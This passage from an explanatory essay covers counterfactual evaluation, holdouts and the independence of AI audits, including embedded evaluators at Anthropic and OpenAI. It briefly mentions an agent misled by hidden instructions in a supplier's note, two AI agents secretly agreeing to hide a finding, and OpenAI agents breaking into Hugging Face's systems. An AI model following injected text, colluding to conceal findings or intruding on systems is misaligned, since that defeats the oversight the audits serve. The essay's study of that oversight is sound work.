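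Ensign and colleagues correct the records by discarding some of them. If the officer goes to area A on 90% of days and to area B on the rest, and the crime rates are equal, the officer records nine crimes in A for every one in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves equal numbers from the two areas. In simulations with the Oakland data, the method brought the patrols close to the right split. It works only if the officer sometimes visits both areas and records crime equally well in each.

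All of this evidence comes from models and simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised field trial in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when patrols followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts also worked from police records, so both could have had the same bias.

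### Letting some flagged payments through

Suppose the invented company has a filter that blocks payments it rates as likely fraud. In one month, it blocks 5,000 of 100,000 payments. Of the 95,000 it accepts, 1,000 turn out to be fraudulent. If the company's records count every blocked payment as fraud, the filter's precision (the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent) is 100%, and its recall (the share of all fraud that it blocks) is 5,000 out of 6,000, or 83%.

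The company now picks 250 of the flagged payments at random and lets them through, and 150 prove fraudulent. Precision is therefore about 60%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{250}} \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If 60% of all 5,000 flagged payments are fraudulent, the filter flagged about 3,000 frauds and missed 1,000, so its recall is 75%. It also blocks about 2,000 legitimate payments a month. The old records could not have shown this, because they don't show whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be legitimate.

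*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat), an account by a manager at the payments company Stripe, describes letting through a random 5% of the payments that the fraud model would have blocked. Without such a sample, a model retrained a year later did much worse than the original. Changes in fraudsters' behaviour could not explain so large a drop. The first model had been blocking most of the fraud that its successor needed to learn from, so the successor learned mainly from the kinds that the first one missed.

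### Weighting by the chance of selection

A payment that the filter rates as almost certain fraud is expensive to let through and seldom changes anyone's mind. Manapat therefore recommends letting through more of the borderline payments and very few of the worst. For the company, that might look like this:

| Risk score | Flagged | Chance of being let through | Let through | Fraudulent | Estimated fraud |
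|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 3,000 | 1 in 15 | 200 | 80 | 1,200 |
| High | 2,000 | 1 in 40 | 50 | 45 | 1,800 |

Each borderline payment in the sample stands for 15 flagged payments and each high-scoring one for 40. In general, a case whose chance of selection is $\pi_i$ gets the weight $1/\pi_i$, and the estimated number of frauds is the sum of the weights of the fraudulent cases:

$$\text{estimated fraud} = \sum_{\text{frauds let through}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

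The total is again 3,000, so precision is 60%. Without the weights, precision would seem to be 50% (125 of 250), because the sample contains too many borderline cases. This design lets through 125 frauds instead of 150, and its standard error is slightly smaller. Discarding crime records in proportion to patrols is a version of the same correction.

The company can use the same sample to test rules it has never used. If it blocked only the high scores, precision would be 90% and recall 45% (1,800 of 4,000). It can also retrain the filter on the sample, as long as it applies the same weights.

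Estimates become unstable when the chance of letting a payment through is very small. If Stripe let through one in 10,000 of the payments with the top score, each one counted as 10,000 payments in its estimates. The estimates covered a moving 90-day window, so they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Ten attempts in a row on the same card aren't independent cases, so Manapat advises letting through or blocking the whole checkout session.

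### Predictions that prompt treatment

In medicine, the outcome is often recorded, but the prediction has changed it. Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat these patients because of their high risk scores, and only 10% have a heart attack. If the hospital retrains the score on these records, it will give patients with the same symptoms a 10% risk, and doctors may stop treating people who still need it.

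I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A new model for deaths lost 8% to 15% when the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. A hospital with several models therefore needs some patients whose care none of them influences.

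Monitoring a model's accuracy after launch can fail to show whether the model helps or harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, so its measured accuracy stays the same or improves. A model that helps doctors save high-risk patients can look less accurate, because fewer of the deaths it predicts occur.

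The remedy is a holdout, a random share of patients whose doctors treat them without seeing the score. The hospital retrains the score on these patients only. It can also compare their health with everyone else's to find out whether the score helps.

Patients who were scored but not treated are a poor substitute for a random sample. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that most of these patients had low scores, which is why their doctors left them untreated.

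### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout gives everyone else a more accurate score but leaves more people without one. Suppose each of the $n$ people in the holdout suffers an extra harm $h$, and the score's errors cost each of the $N$ people in the population $a/n$ on average. The total harm and the size that minimises it are approximately

$$nh + \frac{Na}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{h}}$$

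A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout only twice as large.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) calculated the best holdout size for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a best size of about 10,300 and another about 13,300. The expected totals were 8,172 and 8,164 cases, so the exact size hardly matters. They advise choosing too large a holdout over too small a one, because harm can rise faster below the best size than above it.

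Based on the researchers' figures, the women in the smaller holdout would have very roughly 15 to 30 more cases than if their doctors had used the score, while the score would prevent at least 600 cases across the population. The researchers didn't have the original data, so these numbers depend on published averages and simulated patients.

### When a holdout does too much harm

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two real scores. SPARRA estimates a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors treat it as one piece of information among many, and a patient without a score can still get every treatment, so the researchers think a holdout could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients who may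 need life-saving treatment at once. The researchers conclude that a holdout for this model would be a gross violation of research ethics even if the patients agreed.

Asking for volunteers respects people's choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a score trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. A health service could instead withhold the score from whole hospitals or districts picked at random. Everyone in one place then gets the same care, though care differs between places. A few unusual hospitals can also distort the results.

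One easier option is for the company to set a monthly limit on the fraud it accepts, refund any cardholder who loses money and let through only payments under £50, although the results would cover only small payments. Having staff investigate a random sample of flagged payments is safer still, but the company would learn only whether staff think a payment is fraudulent, not how it would have turned out, and the staff may trust the filter too much.

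Some decisions are too serious to randomise. For bail, Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose courts assign cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 80%. An analyst can have the algorithm choose which of the first judge's released defendants to jail until 80% of that judge's defendants remain free, then compare the results with the second judge's. The method can't test the algorithm on defendants whom the more lenient judge jailed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent the outcome from being observed. For patients whose outcomes are missing for this reason, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened, and it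 evaluates these patients separately from those with clear outcomes.

### Running the system silently

Before launch, an organisation can run a system on live cases without showing anyone the results. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends this to check how accurate a model is for local patients and for particular groups, and how many alerts it would produce. No patient loses care they would otherwise have had. But a silent run can't show whether staff would act on the alerts, or whether patients would be better off if they did.

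A silent run can also have missing outcomes. If the company tests a new payment filter while the old one keeps blocking payments, nobody will learn whether the blocked ones were fraudulent. The company still needs to let through a sample of everything the old filter would block, including payments the new filter would accept.

The silent method remains useful after launch. If the hospital calculates scores for the holdout patients but hides the scores from doctors, it can measure their accuracy on people whose treatment they didn't affect. Its records will then contain warnings that no doctor saw, so someone should decide in advance which warnings are too urgent to hide.

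### Models trained on their own output

A language model can change its successors' training data, because people publish what it writes on the internet, where developers collect text. Suppose one customer message in 100 is about a rare fault, and each new model learns from 100 messages written by the previous one and reproduces the topics in the proportions it saw. The chance that none of the 100 messages is about the fault is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and if that happens, no later model will write about it.

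This loss of quality over generations is called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

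Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't throw away their old data each time. In a simple statistical model, they show that the error grows steadily if new synthetic data replaces the old. If the synthetic data is added to everything collected so far, the error stays below a fixed limit, because each round contributes less than the one before:

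$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its original level. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports language model retraining results consistent with this more optimistic conclusion.

Keeping all the data isn't fully realistic either. The training set grows every round, and developers with a fixed budget can use only part of it. They also filter synthetic text for quality, which the simplest experiments leave out. Total collapse seems unlikely for a developer that keeps its human data, but its models could still get worse on rare topics, and average scores would hardly show it.

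The company faces a small version of this problem if it retrains its assistant on replies that staff wrote with the assistant's drafts. It could have staff answer a random 5% of requests without drafts and use those replies both for training and for comparison with the assistant's answers.

### How long to keep a holdout

A holdout has to last at least until the outcomes are known. Manapat allows about 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, while SPARRA's predictions take a year to check. After that, the system's owners still need a holdout for as long as they use and retrain the system, because customers, patients and fraudsters change.

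The burden of being outside the system doesn't have to fall on the same people throughout. A company can draw a new sample of payments every month, and a hospital can draw new patients for each update. But to measure effects that build up slowly, the same people have to stay outside the system long enough for those effects to appear.

The ethical objection also grows with time. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that once doctors have built a tool into their routine, patients without its output may be at risk or get less than their fair share of care.

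A holdout is hard to add once a score is in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the third version of SPARRA came into use in 2012–13 and that the data for the fourth covers 2013 to 2018. Family doctors could see the old scores during those years, so the new version may underestimate the risk of the patients those doctors helped. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise planning a score's updates before it goes into use.

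### The Facebook feed that changed

Even a random comparison group can mislead if its treatment changes during the study. Around the 2020 US election, academic researchers and Meta ran experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023), a random group got a chronological feed for three months while the control group kept the standard feed, ranked by an algorithm. The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources but did not significantly affect their political polarisation.

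Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made emergency changes to the standard feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using other Facebook data, they estimated that the share of misinformation in people's feeds fell by at least 24%. The control group therefore spent part of the study seeing less misinformation than the standard feed usually showed.

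Suppose both feeds normally contain 4% misinformation, and emergency changes cut that to 3% in the ranked feed. In the experiment, ranking would then appear to reduce misinformation by a quarter, although it makes no difference in ordinary months.

Guess and colleagues defended their comparison by saying that it used the feed Facebook was running at the time, and that their article had warned against assuming the same results in other circumstances. Random assignment supports that narrower claim, since both groups lived through the same election. But many readers wanted to know what Facebook's ordinary algorithm does, and the control feed was the wrong baseline for that question.

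An auditor who uses a company's standard service as the control should get a dated list of every change to it, and the right to analyse the periods before and after each change separately. If the company won't provide the list, the auditor can plot the control group's results on a control chart and look for sudden shifts. The chart would not show a change made before the study began.

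## Giving the audit to an outside party

In the Facebook study, Meta ran the feed that served as the control, so the academics' comparison depended on Meta's choices. A company in that position can mislead people even if all the numbers it reports are correct.

Suppose the invented company's updated assistant gives wrong information in 45 of 1,000 refund requests, or 4.5%. The February version did so in 2%, so the rise of 2.5 percentage points exceeds the agreed limit of two. The company can still make the result look acceptable in several ways:

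- It picks the January version as the baseline. That version had a bug and was wrong 3.5% of the time, so the rise shrinks to one point.
- It supplies logs without the 100 chats that customers broke off, 25 of which contained wrong information. That leaves 20 errors in 900 chats, or 2.2%.
- It lets the auditor measure everything properly, then deletes the refund result from the published report as a trade secret.

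Hiring an outside auditor does not prevent misleading results if the company keeps control of the baseline, the records and the report, even when the auditor's arithmetic is correct.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Accountants' codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do auditor and system share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
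|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators, who review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fakes records from the start |
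| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An ordinary log gets a 1 for evidence, because whoever runs the server can edit it. A 2 requires the company to sign its records and regularly deposit a checksum of them with an outsider, so that a later edit would show. A 3 requires the system to run on hardware that certifies which program produced each record, though this doesn't show that the program behaved well.

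If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can get at most a 1 for technology.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the audited company's own model to read the system's own account of its behaviour, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. The argument is that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved pass. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor using the same model will miss the same faults, and false records can support any conclusion.

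### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports mismatches. They consider three ways of auditing it. In the first, the agent writes a monthly report on itself. In the second, the company's internal audit team uses another agent from the same model family to repeat the matching from the provider's logs. In the third, an outside firm uses another maker's model and a fixed matching program, and both sides' records come from secure hardware.

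The table shows how many of the faults that the agent itself missed would be caught and reported:

| Fault | Self-report (0, 0, 0) | Internal audit (1, 0, 1) | Outside audit (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note contains hidden instructions to ignore a mismatch | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice names a different payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
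| The two agents secretly agree to hide a finding | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

Nobody has run these audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated every figure from values they had assumed. They suppose that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of the misses of two agents from one family have a shared cause. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches and an outside firm 90%:

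$$0.6 \times 9.9\% = 5.9\% \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 85.9\% = 77.3\%$$

With other reasonable values, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the fixed program helps only with the faults it was written to find. The zeros in the middle column stay the same whatever the values, assuming the last two faults leave no trace in a log that somebody can edit. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors find by their own testing, which could be a lot.

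The table shows that an internal team can work hard and honestly and still have almost no chance of finding certain faults. We can't use it to estimate how many faults a real audit would catch.

### Should the lowest grade decide?

The three scales measure different things, so a 2 for control may not be equivalent to a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level of one scale in two would change some audits' grades even if the audits stayed the same.

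Grading an audit by its lowest score also hides large differences. In the same calculation, an internal team with different technology and secure records (1, 3, 3) and a regulator's auditor who relies on editable logs (3, 3, 1) both get a 1. The internal team catches at least 51.6% of every kind of fault, while the regulator's auditor catches none of the faults that were rewritten in the logs. The internal team's minimum is also higher than the 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on every scale.

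Ghanem and Al-Bander tried other rules on all 64 combinations of grades. Multiplying the three grades predicted the results slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them was much worse, because it overstated the protection in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. They keep the lowest grade as a summary, partly because it points to the weakest part of the audit, but want auditors to publish all three. A buyer should also ask for all three, since an audit graded "1, 3, 3" needs quite different improvements from one graded "3, 3, 1".

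Most outside audits of algorithms today score a 2 for control, because the audited company hires and pays the auditor. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the audited system catches as few as 8.9% of some faults, far fewer than the internal team that uses different technology. If that is even roughly right, a company that pays for a well-known outside firm should first ask which AI the firm will use.

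### What the records cover

Records can be impossible to forge and still leave out most of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that stored checksums for 3,413 public web addresses. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 readings ended at exactly that point. The checksums for those 74 readings were correct, but only for the first part of each file, so a better-protected log would have preserved the same incomplete data.

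They therefore want every important record to come with a statement of whether the recording finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. Without that statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains. The statement is separate from the evidence grade, because a record can be genuine or forged whether or not it is complete.

For the invented company, the auditor would learn from the statement that 100 of the 1,000 chats were missing. The auditor has seen 20 errors in the other 900, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2% (20 of 1,000) to 12% (120 of 1,000). The auditor could no longer use the reassuring figure of 2.2% (20 of 900).

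Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors who have measured their own performance to publish their miss rate and false alarm rate together, because an auditor could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging everything.

### Money, conflicts and access

A company that pays for audits can also choose which ones to publish. Suppose an audit has an 80% chance of finding a certain fault. If the company commissions five independent audits, the chance that at least one misses it is

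$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

and the company can publish that one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, to wait first. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

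In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), over 100 signatories say that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment may depend on the findings.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internals, information about how it was trained and how the company uses its computing power, records of the company's safety decisions, and its staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI could summarise it for them. Using AI summaries is risky if the audited company's own model produces them.

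They also define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, then, readers of any audit of a leading AI company have to assume that it didn't deceive its auditors about something important. (Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such evaluations and would benefit from demand for more.)

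### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions.

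According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was in it. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

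Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners, so METR gets about a 2 for control. The old models and logs that serve as the reference are also on Anthropic's systems. Unless Anthropic deposits checksums of those logs with an outsider, the evidence gets at most a 1, however much METR's staff can read.

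An earlier METR assessment shows how editing can change what a report conveys. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private report.

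The public statement was defensible, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below two. METR could see the problem only because it had both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

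Anthropic then redacted METR's work. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent cuts, though readers still have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says the details could show others how to go faster.

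### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the assessors' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak with |
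| METR | Whether a model from OpenAI's largest training run of one kind behaves as intended, and how well OpenAI monitors it | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish |

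Under the terms of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research negotiated a right to explain the limits of its work in public, so readers can at least learn what it couldn't examine. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the pilot.

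OpenAI controls the reference here too. Transluce, for example, will start from tests that OpenAI designed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will review the scope of those tests as well as their quality, so they should be able to point out what is missing. Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit because, if it helps fix a model, it will partly be judging its own work.

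Critics compare the terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

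Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge but welcomes the programme, since the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it. That seems fair. The access is also better than before, when most evaluators got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before then, and argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

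### Audits required by law

Either company could end these voluntary arrangements. Legal requirements are harder to avoid, but so far they mostly concern the first of the three grades.

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the law's definition of an independent auditor covers only who controls the auditor. An auditor can meet that definition while working entirely from records the employer compiled, so the employer may still hold the reference data.

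Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, but a model may change several times without notice between audits. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. An annual audit would also be more useful if the auditor kept a frozen copy of the model or its saved answers from one year to the next, because otherwise the developer chooses what counts as last year's model.

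Under the European Union's AI Act, some providers of high-risk systems may check their own conformity, while others need a notified body, an organisation that the authorities have approved to check it. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the first arrangement a 1 for control and the second a 3. The 3 looks too high, because the Act lets most providers choose which notified body to use. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require protection against later editing, so the provider can still control the evidence under either arrangement. In June 2026 the EU postponed these obligations to December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the other.

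Standards and official guidance have the same gap. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI, covers impartiality but not shared technology or the protection of evidence. British guidance for public bodies, published in September 2026, recommends keeping logs and having people outside the project team do the testing. A team could do both and record a lower risk as a result, but still get a grade of 0 because its testers used models from the same family as the system's and its operators could rewrite the logs.

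### Arguments against letting outsiders in

Giving outsiders access creates more ways for secrets to leak. This worry is reasonable because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to publicly available models. AI companies also fear that evaluators will carry ideas to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic has chosen to keep the work of the six METR employees hidden even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

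Security can also become a pretext for withholding findings, because the facts that would help a competitor are often the ones that show how dangerous a model is. The same article reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, though each partly disputes this. It also reports that some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Agreeing on narrow categories of secret information before the audit is safer, because neither side yet knows which findings they will affect.

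Cost is a smaller problem for the largest companies than for everyone else. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months to cover one kind of risk at one developer. A company with a customer service assistant can't afford that and doesn't need it. Such a company could instead protect only the records that support the audit's conclusions. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend this regardless of cost, because permanent records of everything would threaten people's privacy.

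Few people have the necessary skills, and the same organisations keep reappearing. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect both audits. The shortage also leads auditors to rely on AI. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If such agents come from the audited company, the technology grade falls to 0 or 1.

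Auditors can depend on a company even if they take no money from it. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. If it offends a developer, it could lose both. Disclosing payments would not reveal this pressure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also approved which of their non-public information the report could include.

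False assurance may be the most serious objection to outside audits. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings tested. Hiring a famous auditor doesn't make this easier, but it may lead people to stop asking questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". The best protection is for auditors to state prominently what they didn't examine. Auditors should limit their claims because of this risk, but it is a poor reason to go back to having companies check themselves.

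### Do companies act on the findings?

An audit can be independent, correct and public without changing anything. METR's reviews of Anthropic give mixed evidence on whether audits lead to changes. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with changes covered in an updated review. Six months later, METR judged that the public version of the next report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

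Both cases concern the wording of a report. The evidence would be stronger if a company had delayed or altered a model because of an outsider's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new programmes may achieve little if findings have little influence on such decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators test specific safety claims the developer has made publicly. If a claim proves false, everyone can see whether the company withdraws it.

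The auditor can strengthen the audit by agreeing with the company in advance on what will happen after a bad result. The invented company might promise to return to the February version if wrong answers rise by more than two points. An outsider then only has to check which version is running the next day.

### What to obtain before starting

An auditor has the most bargaining power before signing the contract. The contract should include:

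- Frozen versions of the system and of the baseline, with their instructions and filters. The auditor chooses the baseline, and an outsider holds the checksums. For a new model, this includes copies from during its training.
- Raw records of all the cases, including failed and abandoned ones, with a statement of anything missing. A summary that the company has prepared is no substitute.
- A choice of cases that the company doesn't know in advance. The company first deposits a checksum of its full list of 10,000 requests, and only then does the auditor draw 200 at random and contact those customers. If 100 of the 10,000 records are false, the sample will include at least one of them about 87% of the time.
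- Freedom to publish the findings, good or bad. The company may correct factual errors and remove kinds of information that both sides listed beforehand. The auditor may say where the cuts affected a conclusion, and any delay has a fixed end date.
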